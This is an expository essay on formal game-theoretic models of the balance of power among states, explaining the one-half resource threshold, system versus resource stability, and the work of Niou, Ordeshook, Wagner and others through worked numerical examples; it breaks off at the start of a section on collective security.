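# The majority-resources threshold in formal models of the balance of power

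## The question the models answer and the ideas they use

The balance of power is one of the oldest ideas in the study of international politics. It says that independent states, each looking after itself, will keep any one of them from conquering the rest, because the states in danger combine against whichever one grows too strong. From the 1950s on, and with most success in the 1980s, political scientists modeled the idea as a mathematical game to find out when it holds. In their best-known models, the threshold is half of all resources. An actor with more than half can beat all the others combined, while an actor with less may face a coalition stronger than itself.

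In these games, several actors hold unequal amounts of a single resource. In Niou and Ordeshook (1990), *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, the resource is infinitely divisible, every state wants more of it, and it also measures a state's ability to win a fight. The total is R, and an actor's part of R is its resource share. No authority above the actors enforces promises or punishes attacks. Political scientists call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean chaos. *The Balance of Power* (Niou, Ordeshook and Rose 1989), the fullest treatment of the subject, uses the word for systems in which any authority or restraint has to come from the actors' own choices. In such a system, a strong actor can defeat a weak one, take its resources and use its added strength to attack the next. The question is what, if anything, would stop it.

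### What the verbal theory claims

Scholars proposed answers to this question long before they built formal models. Quincy Wright, in *A Study of War* (1942), described the balance as a system for keeping every state convinced that aggression would bring "an invincible combination of the others" down on it. Hans Morgenthau, in *Politics Among Nations*, thought that nobody needed to set up such a system, because the struggle between nations that want to overthrow the existing order and nations that want to keep it necessarily produces a balance and policies that aim to preserve it. Morton Kaplan, in *System and Process in International Politics* (1957), stated the idea as rules of conduct for the major states: fight rather than miss a chance to grow, oppose any state or coalition that tends towards predominance, and stop fighting before a major state disappears.

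These writers, and others in the same tradition, did not all describe the same benefit. If Wright is right, no state attacks, so there is peace and no state loses anything by force. George Quester, writing in 1977, described the balance as working during a war, when powers not yet involved join the losing side so that the winner cannot absorb the loser. In his account, wars still happen, and the balance secures only survival. In 1968, Arthur Burns read the classic theory as a hypothesis about the division of power itself, which holds that with more than two powers, politics alone settles into an equilibrium that only changes from outside politics can upset. A McGraw Hill textbook note combines the benefits, describing a balance as desirable because it preserves the independence of countries and creates an equilibrium that promotes order and peace.

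The promise of peace is the least secure of the three. Wagner (1994), in *Peace, War, and the Balance of Power*, surveyed a literature in which scholars had variously argued that an equal distribution of power makes war least likely, that an unequal one does, and that the distribution has no effect. Wagner thought each position follows from some plausible set of premises. The promise of survival depends on whose survival is meant. Russia, Prussia and Austria kept a rough balance among themselves in the late eighteenth century partly by partitioning Poland until nothing of it remained.

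Niou and colleagues complained that scholars could not agree whether "balance of power" meant a theory of conflict and coalitions, a description of international systems, the aims of decision makers or advice on how to achieve peace. Van Belle (1998) repeated the complaint in *Balance of Power and System Stability*, when he set out to test the models. In *System stability and the balance of power*, the third chapter of their book, Niou and colleagues add that earlier theorists had confused assumptions with conclusions. Kaplan's rules illustrate the problem. States that follow a rule against destroying one another will of course survive, but a theory needs to explain why a purely self-interested state would follow the rule when it would gain by breaking it.

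### Two kinds of stability

The formal models deal with the ambiguity by defining two kinds of stability, neither of which requires peace. A system has system stability when no actor in it faces elimination. It has resource stability when no actor or coalition can change the current division of resources, so shares shift only because some economies grow faster than others. Van Belle calls a resource-stable system "frozen". Resource stability implies system stability, since an actor cannot be eliminated if nobody can take its resources, but a system can have system stability without resource stability.

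Three actors with 100 units among them show why. Actor 1 holds 40, actor 2 holds 35 and actor 3 holds 25.

- Actors 2 and 3 combine, 60 against 40, take 10 units from actor 1 and share them equally. The division is now 30, 40, 30.
- Actors 1 and 3 do the same to actor 2, which leaves 35, 30, 35.
- Actors 1 and 2 do it to actor 3, and the division is back at 40, 35, 25.

After three wars, every actor has lost territory once, but none has ever held less than 25 units or more than 40, and the round can begin again. If the victors always have reason to stop after taking 10 units, the system is stable in the sense of survival but has no resource stability. The hard part is determining whether they have such a reason. A rough answer is that a victor that lets the victim vanish also loses its only possible ally against its partner. The models turn this intuition into exact conditions.

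By this standard, the Europe that partitioned Poland was not system stable, because the definition counts every actor, including small ones. Stability also depends on what others could do to an actor, so an actor that has survived only because nobody happened to attack it does not count as safe.

Niou and colleagues devote a separate chapter, *Resource stability and the balance of power*, to the division of resources because they think an unstable division can also upset a system and lead to conflict, even when every state's sovereignty is secure.

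### Games with and without binding agreements

The models need game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, to say what actors "could do" to one another. The difference between its two branches, cooperative and noncooperative, matters more for this subject than for most. In a cooperative game, the players can make binding agreements. The encyclopedia entry *Game Theory* describes a noncooperative game as one with no mechanism to enforce what the players agree on. An agreement then lasts only as long as each party does better by keeping it than by breaking it. The labels don't refer to friendliness, so two states that sign an enforceable treaty to dismember a third are playing a cooperative game.

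The basic solution for noncooperative games is the Nash equilibrium, a set of plans, one per player, such that no player would do better by changing its own plan while the others keep theirs. This concept is too permissive for games that unfold over time, because it allows equilibria that rest on threats a player would never carry out. Suppose state B holds a border province worth 10 to whichever state holds it. State A can demand the province, and B threatens to respond with a war that would cost each side 30. If A believes the threat, it demands nothing, and neither state has any reason to change its plan, so this is a Nash equilibrium. But if A did make the demand, B would give up the province, because it would rather lose 10 than 30.

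Subgame perfection is the stricter standard that removes such cases. It requires every player's plan to be the best available one in each situation the game could reach, including situations that would not arise if everyone followed their plans. Where the players move in turn and see each other's moves, one can find these equilibria by starting from the last possible choice and working backwards. In the quarrel over the province, the result is that A demands and B yields. The same test applies to promises. If an ally promises to leave its partner alone once their common enemy has gone, the promise counts under subgame perfection only if the ally would still want to keep it then.

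Wagner (1986) built a noncooperative model of this sort in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, and he warned readers not to confuse two meanings of "equilibrium". Writers on the balance of power use the word to mean that states hold one another in check. In game theory, it means a set of plans, each the best response to the others, and those plans may include the strongest state's conquest of the others. Wagner wanted to find out whether the equilibria of the game allow the system to break down.

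Cooperative game theory leaves out the order of moves and records only what each coalition could get for itself. The characteristic function v assigns to each coalition S the total v(S) that its members can secure whatever the outsiders do. A division of the total is in the core if the members of every coalition S together receive at least v(S), so that no coalition could do better on its own. If a division is outside the core, some coalition has both the power and the motive to replace it.

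### Riker's problem

In *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962), William Riker concluded from games of this kind that "fundamental instability seems inherent and ineradicable" in politics, whereas most models of economic activity settle into some equilibrium.

Suppose that any coalition with more than half of the resources can take everything, so that v(S) = R, and that v(S) = 0 for any coalition with less than half. If no single actor holds as much as half, the core is empty. For any actor, all the others together hold more than half, so a division in the core would have to give them the whole of R and leave that actor with nothing. Since this is true of every actor, a division in the core would have to give nothing to everybody, which is impossible because the shares must add up to R.

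This makes bargaining endless. Among the three actors with 40, 35 and 25, any two outweigh the third. Suppose actors 1 and 2 agree to split everything evenly. Actor 3, who is about to lose all it has, offers actor 2 a better deal, with 60 for actor 2 and 40 for itself. Actor 1 then offers actor 3 an even split, which beats 40. Actor 2, now shut out, offers actor 1 the larger part, and so on, because every bargain has a rival that two of the three prefer.

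The core is nonempty only when a single actor starts with more than half of R. That actor can take everything by itself, no other group can block it, and the only division in the core gives it all of R. On this account, a system of independent actors is either permanently unsettled or settled by the destruction of all but one. Neither outcome fits the verbal theory or the long stretches of history in which several unequal states lived side by side. Niou and Ordeshook (1986), in *A Theory of the Balance of Power in International Systems*, conceded that attempts to apply cooperative game theory to the subject had had little success in formalizing the concept or justifying what scholars believed about it.

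Wagner thinks the argument goes wrong by assuming, as the theory of cooperative games does, that coalition agreements are enforceable. He does not blame its assumptions that every gain is somebody else's loss or that the states play only once. Under anarchy, no court can hold states to a treaty, so many bargains that look attractive when agreements are enforceable lose their appeal.

Actors 1 and 2 consider a treaty to eliminate actor 3 and divide its 25 units, with 15 going to actor 1 and 10 to actor 2. If a court could enforce the treaty, actor 2 would sign and gain 10 units. Without a court, actor 2 refuses, because the new division would be 55 to 45. Actor 1 would then hold more than half, and no third party would be left to help actor 2, so its gain would last only until actor 1 attacked. This helps make sense of an odd finding in Wagner's article, that a greater ability to make binding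 agreements may make an international system less stable.

Niou and Ordeshook made similar changes to the assumptions. Their leaders want resources but put their countries' survival first, and before joining an alliance or entering a war they work out what game they will be in afterwards. This ranking comes from the realist school of international relations, which explains politics by the pursuit of power and security. In *Summary and conclusions*, the closing chapter of the 1989 book, Niou and colleagues trace it to Kenneth Waltz, who held that states' ultimate concern was security, not power. The same chapter shows that the break with the older approach was only partial, since much of the book's reasoning still comes from cooperative game theory. Wagner in 1986, and Niou and Ordeshook in 1990, instead modeled each move in sequence and allowed no binding agreements.

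Foresight alone does not save actor 3. Its two enemies could instead divide its 25 units so that actor 1 gets 10 and actor 2 gets 15, leaving each with 50. Neither could then overcome the other, so both could safely sign the treaty, and actor 3 would be eliminated. Actor 3's survival depends on whether it can break up even this bargain with an offer of its own.

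## The Niou, Ordeshook and Rose model and the meaning of one half

Actor 3 can break up the bargain by giving 10 of its 25 units to actor 1, which makes the division 50, 35, 15. Actor 1 then has half of the total, as it would have had after the war, and actor 3 survives. Niou and Ordeshook included such payments in their 1986 model, restated the model in the opening section of a 1987 article, *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*, and developed it with Gregory Rose in the 1989 book. Actor 1's reasons for accepting the payment and then leaving actor 3 alone depend on a handful of assumptions.

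### The assumptions

In plain words, they are these:

- The total, R, stays constant, and an actor can hand over any part of its resources to another.
- Every actor knows what all the others hold and what they want.
- In a fight, the larger side always wins and takes the resources of the smaller. Equal sides cannot defeat each other.
- Every actor wants as much as it can get, but no gain is worth its own elimination.
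- An actor that could gain the same amount by war or by a peaceful transfer prefers the transfer.

The most important rule is that the larger side wins. In *Basic elements of a model and definitions of stability*, the second chapter of the book, Niou and colleagues call it the only explicit rule that defines the structure of their game. Luck, skill and terrain play no part, so a side with 51 units is as certain to beat a side with 49 as one with 5. Snyder (1991), in *Alliances, balance, and stability*, a review of the book, took "resources" to mean "military power potential". An actor that gives up a province also gives up the soldiers, mines and harvests that made it useful in war, and in the model these are worth as much to the new owner as to the old one.

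The preference for peaceful gains settles ties. Snyder could not see the reason for it, since the basic model also makes war costless. Actors 1 and 2 plan to finish with 50 units each, and actor 3's payment also brings actor 1 to exactly 50. If actor 1 did not care how it reached 50, the payment might not save actor 3. Any cost of fighting, however small, would give actor 1 the same preference, so the assumption is less arbitrary than it seems.

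### Threats and the answers to them

A winning coalition is a set of actors that together hold more than half of R. An actor that holds more than half is predominant, and one that holds exactly half is near-predominant.

A threat consists of a winning coalition and a new division of resources that it proposes to impose. Under the new division, no member loses resources and at least one outsider loses some or all of its resources. The coalition has to be winning because outsiders are free to take the victim's side. If actor 2, with 35 units, tried to conquer actor 3 alone, actor 1 could join actor 3 and beat actor 2 by 65 to 35. An actor will also not join a threat that leaves a partner predominant, because that partner would eliminate it next.

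The victim's reply is a counterthreat, a rival proposal that some of the attackers like at least as well as the original threat. It breaks up the threat if the remaining attackers can no longer win. A counterthreat is viable only if the actor that makes it survives. The victim would not survive if it won over an attacker by ceding everything it owns, or by ceding so much that the attacker became predominant and returned for the rest.

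Actor 3's payment passes these tests, and it is worth going through them one at a time.

1. Actors 1 and 2 hold 75 of the 100 units between them. They threaten to absorb actor 3 and finish with 50 each.
2. Actor 3 offers actor 1 an immediate transfer of 10 units.
3. Actor 2 cannot outbid this offer. If it let actor 1 have more than 50, it would be at actor 1's mercy. Actor 1 can therefore get 50 by war or 50 by gift, and it prefers the gift.
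4. Without actor 1, actor 2 is not a winning coalition, and the threat collapses.

Actor 1's restraint afterwards rests on its incentives, not on gratitude or a promise. If it attacked actor 3 again, actor 2 would have to defend actor 3, because a victory would leave actor 1 with 65 units and make actor 2 the next victim. Actors 2 and 3 hold 50 units together, so the attack would fail. Actor 1 also has nothing to gain from a new plot with actor 2, which could offer it no more than the 50 units it already has. Only actor 2 would benefit, and the argument depends on actor 1 declining.

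### Holding the leader at half

The same reasoning works with more actors. Suppose five actors hold 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40, so that R is 300 and half of it is 150. Actors 1, 2 and 3 threaten to eliminate actor 5 and divide its 40 units, with 20 for actor 1 and 10 each for actors 2 and 3. Actor 5 offers actor 1 a transfer of 30. The attackers can raise their own offer to 30 for actor 1 and 5 each for actors 2 and 3, but they cannot go higher, because with 31 more units actor 1 would be predominant. Both offers now give actor 1 the same amount, and it accepts the peaceful one. Actor 1 ends with 150, and actor 5 survives with 10.

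Actor 5 must transfer exactly 30 units. If it gave only 29, actor 1 would have 149 and could still join a new coalition to gain one more unit, perhaps against actor 5 again. If actor 5 gave 31, actor 1 would return to take actor 5's remaining 9.

The division is now 150, 50, 50, 40, 10. The four smaller actors hold 150 between them, which is exactly enough to stop actor 1 but not to defeat it, so they need all four to fight. If actor 4 stayed out while actor 1 attacked the others, actor 1 would face 110 units and win. Allied states often have a reason to stay out and let their partners fight, but actor 4 does not, because it knows that the others would lose without it and that actor 1 would attack it next.

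In this example, the strongest actor has grown by a quarter at the expense of one of the weakest, and now no actor can threaten another. Wright's "invincible combination", by contrast, was supposed to form against an aggressor. Checking the leader here means holding it at half of all resources, and if it starts below half, a threatened actor may do this by giving it resources.

An actor can save itself in this way if its own resources are larger than the gap between the leader and one half. Writing r₁ for the largest share and rᵢ for the share of the actor under threat, the condition is

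rᵢ > R/2 − r₁.

If the leader has 120, it is 30 short of half, and an actor with 40 can transfer that amount and keep 10. If the leader has 100, it is 50 short, and an actor with 40 has too little to close the gap. So as the leader gets closer to half, smaller actors can secure their safety by transferring resources to it.

A threatened actor needs a different response if it holds too little to raise another actor to half of all resources. Suppose that five actors hold 60 units each, and actors 1, 2 and 3 threaten to eliminate the other two and finish with 100 each. Even if actor 4 gave everything it has to one other actor, that actor would have only 120 units, short of the 150 that make up half. But actors 4 and 5 can propose a coalition to actor 3 against actors 1 and 2, in which actor 3 would finish with 120 units and actors 4 and 5 with 90 each. Actor 3 does better by changing sides,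 and the new coalition holds 180 units against the 120 held by actors 1 and 2.

Snyder thought that answering with a countercoalition was roughly what other scholars call balancing, which means siding against the stronger or more threatening party. He thought that ceding resources resembled appeasement.

### Which actors can survive

Whether an actor always has one of these answers depends on whether it is essential, meaning that it belongs to at least one minimal winning coalition. A minimal winning coalition is a winning coalition that stops winning if any one member leaves. An actor is essential if some group of other actors holds half or less of the total resources without it and more than half with it. Actors that belong to no minimal winning coalition are inessential.

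The 1986 model's result on survival is that a system has system stability if and only if every actor in it is essential.

An essential actor under threat belongs to some minimal winning coalition, C. The attackers form a winning coalition without the victim, so if C contained all of them, it would still win after the victim left and would not be minimal. At least one attacker is therefore outside C, and C can divide that attacker's share under the threat. C can give the attackers among its own members a little more than they would have held under the threat and still leave something for the victim. The transfer to the leader is the simplest case, in which C consists of the leader and the victim.

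An inessential actor has no such response. Any coalition that wins with it would also win without it, so its partners can drop it and keep its share. It also cannot save itself by transferring resources to another actor. If it could raise that actor to exactly half and keep something for itself, the two together would hold more than half while the other actor alone would not, so the inessential actor would in fact be essential.

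With three actors, none of them above half, the problem never arises, because each can form a minimal winning coalition with at least one of the others. It can arise with four, for example if they hold 100, 100, 90 and 10. None of them is near the half mark of 150. Any two of the large actors form a winning coalition, and no large actor can win with only actor 4, since 100 and 10 make 110. So actor 4 is in no minimal winning coalition. If the three large actors agree to divide its 10 units, it has nothing to offer that would change any of their minds. A party with 10 seats in a parliament of 300 would be in the same position if the other parties had 100, 100 and 90, because any two of them could govern without its votes and none could govern with only its support.

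Every actor can be safe only if none holds more than half of the resources, but this condition is not sufficient. A predominant actor, one with more than half, could take everything, and no other actor would be essential. Even when no actor is predominant, small actors may be inessential, and the one-half threshold alone is not enough to identify them.

An actor's size does not show whether it is safe either. The actor with 10 units is safe in the division 150, 50, 50, 40, 10 but not in 100, 100, 90, 10. Weakening the leader can even endanger a small actor. In the division 150, 70, 70, 10, everybody is essential, but moving 30 units from the leader to actor 2 and 20 to actor 3 produces 100, 100, 90, 10. Actor 4 is now defenseless, although a traditional diplomat would probably call the new division a better balance. The partitions of Poland were loosely similar, with three powers of comparable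 weight around a much weaker neighbor, but other strong states existed and nobody can put reliable numbers on any of them.

### Why shares settle only when one actor holds half

The result on resources is stricter. The division of resources is stable if and only if one actor holds exactly half.

The division of resources cannot change when one actor is near-predominant, meaning that it holds exactly half. The others together hold the other half, so no coalition without it can win. It would fight as part of a coalition only to gain a share above one half, and its partners cannot allow that because a predominant actor, one with more than half, takes the rest. If every actor holds less than half, some winning coalition can always make a threat, and both ways of surviving a threat move resources. A threatened actor can transfer resources to the leader, or it can join a countercoalition that takes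 resources from the actors left outside it.

The three actors with 40, 35 and 25 units can all survive, since there are only three of them and none has more than half the total, but they cannot all count on keeping what they have. The table lists what happens if two of them threaten the third, plan to finish with 50 units each, and receive the smallest transfer that stops them.

| Attackers | Victim | Cheapest payment | Division afterwards |
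|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 10 units to actor 1 | 50, 35, 15 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 10 units to actor 1 | 50, 25, 25 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 15 units to actor 2 | 25, 50, 25 |

In every row, one actor ends up at 50, but which actor that is and how much it receives depend on which coalition forms, and the model's assumptions do not favor one coalition over another. If actors 2 and 3 move first, for example, the strongest actor transfers resources to the second strongest and drops to a tie for last place.

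An equal division of resources is not stable when there are more than two actors. If five actors hold 60 units each, all of them are essential and so can survive, but any three can gain by threatening the other two.

The central argument of the 1989 book rests on this gap between the results. Self-interested states can all keep their sovereignty under anarchy, and in their closing chapter Niou and colleagues claim to have given this idea a theoretical and an empirical foundation. But self-interest does not ordinarily lead to a settled division of wealth and power. The chapter on resources opens with a passage from Robert Keohane, who remarks that political bargains are never permanently valid, so a victory can prove illusory and a defeat short-lived. Niou and colleagues present as their principal conclusion, and as a vindication of the older scholarly intuition, that both kinds of stability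 are possible. The conditions for one are much more demanding than for the other. A great many divisions of resources make every actor essential, while resource stability requires one actor to hold a single exact amount. In later chapters they let resources grow at different rates and add preventive war, the costs of fighting and geography.

### Would anyone pay the leader?

The payment to the leader is the most distinctive part of the theory, and it has attracted the sharpest doubts.

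One of them concerns timing. Wagner reported that Robert Powell and Emerson Niou had independently pointed out the payment to him while he was working on his own game, whose rules did not allow voluntary transfers. He accepted that a victim would rather transfer enough to bring one attacker up to half of all resources than lose more in a war. But he noticed that allowing transfers would produce this outcome only if the other attacker had no chance to respond before the transfer was complete.

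The three-actor example shows why. If actor 3 gives 10 units to actor 1, actor 2 is stuck at 35 with no prospect of gaining anything. Before the transfer goes through, actor 2 can propose that it and actor 3 together take 15 units from actor 1. Actor 2 would finish with 50, and actor 3 would keep its 25 instead of falling to 15. Both prefer this to the transfer, and together they have 60 units to actor 1's 40. The transfer therefore works only if actor 3 can make it quickly, secretly, or in a form that nobody can interrupt, and land and armies seldom change hands that way. This objection weakens the prediction of who transfers resources to whom more than it weakens the result on survival, because actor 3 survives in either case and the division after actor 2's counteroffer, 25, 50, 25, also has one actor at exactly half.

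Snyder's doubt was historical, as he could find no example of a state that had appeased an aggressor to the point of giving it half of the power in the system. He also thought that the model misrepresented what appeasers want. They make concessions to moderate the aggressor's intentions and accept that this will make it stronger. In the model, concessions leave the leader as greedy as before and work only by changing how strength is divided.

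France's surrender to Germany in 1940 resembled the concessions in the model, because France gave up most of what it had and kept a rump state. But Snyder observed that the surrender did not bring Germany close to half of the power in the system, and that the surrender of all of Western Europe would not have done so either. The United States or the Soviet Union would have had to make concessions too. On the model's logic, then, the surrender gave France no lasting security. Germany occupied the rest of the country in November 1942.

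A defender of the model could reply that payments are rare because threats are rare. In the example of five actors with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units, actors 2 and 3 gain nothing from threatening actor 5 if they can foresee that it will respond by paying actor 1. With enough foresight they would not join the threat, and the payment that deterred them would never be made. This explains Snyder's missing cases, but it is hard to reconcile with the result on resources. If potential partners decline to join because they expect to gain nothing, actor 5 may keep all 40 of its units, and a division in which no actor holds half may last.

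Horowitz (2001) reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *The Balance of Power*, an article with the same short title as the book. He argued that the balance-of-power mechanism has much greater formal power than earlier modelers had understood. In his account, the result depends on whether a threatened country must itself be a crucial partner in the coalition that deters the threat. If it must, members of minimal winning coalitions are certain to lose no resources, which is a stronger guarantee than survival. If it is enough that some coalition can deter the threat, whether or not it needs the victim, then even countries that belong to no minimal winning coalition lose nothing.

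If Horowitz is right, the smallest actor in 100, 100, 90, 10 is in danger because it is required to help save itself. Without that requirement, the rivalry of the three large actors could protect it. This is more reassuring than the 1986 result but harder to reconcile with history. Russia, Prussia and Austria had many quarrels with one another and still agreed, in 1772 and again in 1795, on how to divide Poland. Horowitz did not think that real balances always hold, and he explained their failures by factors that his basic model leaves out, including uncertainty combined with a taste for risk, an aversion to conflict, weapons that favor the attacker, economic growth, and political or technological obstacles to changing partners. An aversion to conflict is a particular danger for the division 150, 50, 50, 40, 10, where the defense fails if any one of the four smaller actors would rather not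 fight.

### What the model adds to the arithmetic

The threshold of one half follows from the rule that the larger side always wins. Under that rule, an actor with more than R/2 beats all the others together because they have less than R/2 between them. This argument needs no assumption about information, foresight or the wish to survive. If the rule were different, for example if a defender could hold off a somewhat larger attacker, the threshold would be somewhere else.

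Niou and Ordeshook start from the same half mark as Riker's endless bargaining, but they add leaders who fear for their survival and look ahead. They called the looking ahead their critical assumption. It is why partners refuse to let one of their number pass one half, and everything the model implies about actors below the half mark depends on that refusal. In the model, an actor can be in danger even when nobody is above half, as in the division 100, 100, 90, 10, and equal actors do not always have the least to fight over, as the case of five equal actors shows. Someone who knew only the arithmetic would probably not expect either result.

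Niou and colleagues expected many of their conclusions to agree with older writers, because they had matched their assumptions as closely as they could to what those writers saw as the basic elements of the theory. This is a reasonable way to test whether a traditional theory is consistent, but the agreement is weak evidence that the theory is true, because the premises came from the tradition. The model departs from the tradition in having weak states transfer resources to strong ones, but Snyder looked for a historical case of this and found none.

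Niou and Ordeshook defended the simplicity of their models by comparing them to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. They made the comparison in the working paper behind their 1990 article, about a version without binding agreements, but it applies equally well to the 1986 model. They claimed only that "there exists at least one world" in which a balance of power secures the sovereignty of every state. This doesn't establish that the actual world is similar, but it can refute the view that stability among sovereign states requires the restraints that come from trade, interdependence and international institutions, since a single counterexample is enough to refute a claim of necessity. Snyder noted that the book begins with strict assumptions and relaxes them step by step.

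The comparison suits the result on survival better than the resting point at one half. A little friction changes the motion of a block on a plane only a little, and small shifts in resources likewise need not change which actors survive. In the division 120, 50, 50, 40, 40, one could move nine units from any actor to any other and all five would still be essential. The resting point, however, requires the leader to have exactly half. With 149 units out of 300, a leader can still profit from joining a threat. With 150 it has nothing to gain and the others can just hold it, and with 151 it can take everything. No government has ever been able to measure its rivals' strength that precisely, and none could keep its own strength constant if it did.

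## Models without binding agreements

In the previous section, actor 3 saved itself by making offers that an attacker preferred to the original plan. The 1986 model compares such offers but has no sequence of moves, so it leaves open who makes the first offer, who can reply, and whether an ally that agreed to attack will still want to when the time comes. If the survival result depended on enforceable promises, it would be of little use under anarchy. Wagner, and a few years later Niou and Ordeshook, checked whether it does by building games in which each move must be worth making when its turn comes.

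### The ally that changes sides

Wagner set out his game in extensive form, specifying the order of choices and what each actor knows when it chooses. Each actor decides where to aim its resources, knowing all the choices made before its own. An unopposed attacker absorbs its victim's resources at a fixed rate, and actors need time to redirect their forces.

Suppose actors 1 and 2 attack actor 3 in the earlier example, where the three hold 40, 35 and 25 units. Actor 3 uses all its resources against actor 2, so actor 1 advances unopposed and gradually grows. Once actor 1 holds more than 50 units, actors 2 and 3 together can no longer stop it. Actor 2 therefore has to change sides before then, and actor 3 will readily join it.

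This does not require any actor to keep a promise. Actor 2 breaks its agreement to attack actor 3 and rescues actor 3 because it would otherwise be the next victim.

How much actor 3 keeps depends on how fast actor 1 absorbs resources and how fast actor 2 can turn its army around. Suppose actor 1 absorbs one unit a week and actor 2 needs three weeks to turn its army. Then actor 2 must start turning by the time actor 1 holds 47, or it will arrive too late. Wagner admitted that the exact amount left to the victim was a somewhat artificial result of his assumptions about these speeds. He cared more about the general point that attackers cannot stop one another from profiting unequally when they divide a victim, and that this helps to keep victims independent. He suggested the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

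Wagner found that systems of two, three, four or five actors can all be stable when total resources are fixed, so that one actor's gain is always another's loss. He also found that conflict of interest promotes stability, which fits the account above. Actor 2 watches actor 1's gains closely because each gain makes actor 1 more dangerous to it. If the two could prosper together, actor 2 might let actor 1 gain more.

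Wagner concluded that, in one well-defined sense, the most stable system has three actors, although much of the older literature had favored larger numbers. The number of safe divisions of resources may explain why. Two actors are safe only if they are exactly equal, because any difference lets the larger one win. Three are safe whenever none holds more than half of the resources. With four or five, some divisions that meet this condition include an inessential actor.

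States can survive and still fight a good deal. Wagner found that each type of system has at least one division of power that brings peace as well as survival, and that the more durable of these peaceful divisions are unequal. He also distinguished bipolar peaceful divisions, dominated by two powers, from multipolar ones, with several. Each kind behaves to some degree as older writers had said it would.

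His rules left out voluntary transfers. If transfers are allowed, the payment that Powell and Niou suggested to him becomes the only equilibrium, as long as the attacker prefers peaceful gains and its partner cannot respond in time. A game that includes transfers therefore needs a rule for who may respond to them.

### Five steps

Niou and Ordeshook built a game without binding agreements in *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (1990) and used it again in *Alliances in Anarchic International Systems* (1994). Each round has five steps.

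1. **Offer.** One actor either leaves the division of resources alone or proposes a threat, naming a winning coalition and the new division it would impose.
2. **Acceptance.** The actors named in the coalition accept or refuse.
3. **Reply.** If they accept, a threatened actor may propose a counterthreat to some of the attackers, or transfer resources to one of them.
4. **Execution.** If no reply breaks up the threat, the coalition carries it out.
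5. **Repeat.** The new division becomes the starting point for the next round, unless one actor now holds exactly half, in which case the game ends.

An actor that accepts a threat in step 2 can desert in step 3 without penalty. So a coalition reaches step 4 only if its members prefer carrying out the threat to anything the victims can offer. The payment to the leader, which was central to the argument in the 1986 model, is now one of several possible replies, and a victim will use it only if it has no better option.

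The best plan is hard to find because a coalition can divide its gains in endless ways. Niou and Ordeshook simplify the problem by focusing on what they call primary threats. A primary threat brings the coalition's largest member to exactly half of all resources, the most its partners can safely allow, without taking resources from any other member.

### Three actors with 120, 100 and 80 units

The total here is 300, so half is 150. Any two actors form a winning coalition, which gives three primary threats.

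| Coalition | Victim | Division afterwards | Better offer available to a member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 150, 100, 50 | Actor 2 could have 150 by joining actor 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2 | 150, 70, 80 | None |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 70, 150, 80 | None |

Actors 1 and 2 are the strongest pair, and they never ally against actor 3. If they tried, actor 1 would rise to 150 and actor 2 would stay at 100. Actor 3 would then propose to actor 2 that they take 50 units from actor 1 instead, which would give actor 2 150 and let actor 3 keep its 80. Actors 2 and 3 both prefer this outcome, so the original threat fails.

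The other two coalitions do not have this weakness. Actor 3 is the smaller partner in both, so no primary threat would raise it to half, and it has no reason to switch partners. Its partner already gets 150. Niou and Ordeshook call such coalitions advantaged, which in effect means that their victims have no primary threat that could tempt a member away.

If actors 1 and 3 threaten actor 2, actor 2 cannot break them up. It can only give 30 units to actor 1, which brings actor 1 to 150 and ends the game before anyone takes more. If actors 2 and 3 threaten actor 1, actor 1 gives 50 units to actor 2. Either of the two larger actors may end with 70, depending on which threat comes first, but the smallest keeps 80 in both cases.

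The leader may lose more than 40 percent of its resources despite its strength, and the weakest actor, Actor 3, is the only one certain to lose nothing. Actor 3 benefits because both of the others want its support and it threatens neither of them. Its position resembles that of a small party in parliament that can put either of two large parties into government but will never lead a government itself.

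The result also rules out one outcome that the cooperative version allowed. With 40, 35 and 25 units, that version had three possible outcomes, one for each pair of attackers, and in one of them actor 3 transferred 10 units to the leader. This cannot happen under the five steps, because actor 3 can turn to actor 2 instead. Wagner had raised the same counteroffer in objecting to the transfer.

Actor 1, facing a fall to 70, could still offer actor 3 half of all resources. Together they would take 70 units from actor 2, leaving the three actors with 120, 30 and 150. Actor 3 would surely prefer 150 to 80. This is not a primary threat, because it raises the smaller partner to half, but no rule forbids actor 1 from proposing it.

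Actor 3 has to anticipate that actor 2, now facing a fall to 30, would offer actor 1 the division 150, 100, 50, and that actor 1 would accept. That leaves actor 3 with 50, so actor 3 would go back to actor 2 and propose 70, 150, 80, which returns everyone to where they were before actor 1 acted. If the actors expect one another to behave the same way each time, actor 1 gains nothing by starting this cycle and actor 3 gains nothing by following. Riker's endless bidding is still possible, and it stops only because the actors can see that they would gain nothing from it.

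### Who survives

If every actor is essential, no actor is eliminated, so the central claim of the 1986 model survives the loss of binding agreements.

The protection holds only while an actor is essential in the current division, and a threat that takes just part of its resources can change that. In the example of five actors with 60 units each, all are essential. If actors 1, 2 and 3 take 30 units from each of the other two, the division becomes 80, 80, 80, 30, 30. Any two of the large actors now hold 160, which is enough to win, while one large actor with both small ones has only 140. Actors 4 and 5 are still independent but no longer essential, so a second threat can eliminate them.

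Such a threat stops short of half of all resources, so it is not a primary one, and actors 4 and 5 would try to break it up by luring actor 3 away. Still, a small actor facing several threats in sequence must survive each with enough resources left to matter in the next. In *Realism Versus Neoliberalism* (1991), Niou and Ordeshook wrote more bluntly than they had a year earlier that a balance of power equilibrium does not guarantee every country's security, and that countries in it have to monitor their relative share of resources.

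That finding gives a reason for realists' concern with relative gains, which critics often regard as an obsession. If an actor survives because others need its resources to form a majority, a treaty that makes it richer can still be bad for it. In the example of five equal actors, suppose that trade raised the resources of actors 1, 2 and 3 from 60 to 120 each and those of actors 4 and 5 from 60 to 70 each. Any two of the large actors would hold 240 out of 500, just short of half, so actors 4 and 5 would still be needed. If the large actors instead grew to 150 each, any two would hold 300 out of 590, which is a majority. The small actors would no longer be needed, although each would have more than it began with.

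### An agreement to threaten no one

The same game has a second equilibrium, called collective security. Every actor agrees not to threaten anyone and to join in punishing any actor that does. No court enforces this agreement either. Each actor complies because it expects the others to punish it for a violation, and they have reason to do so.

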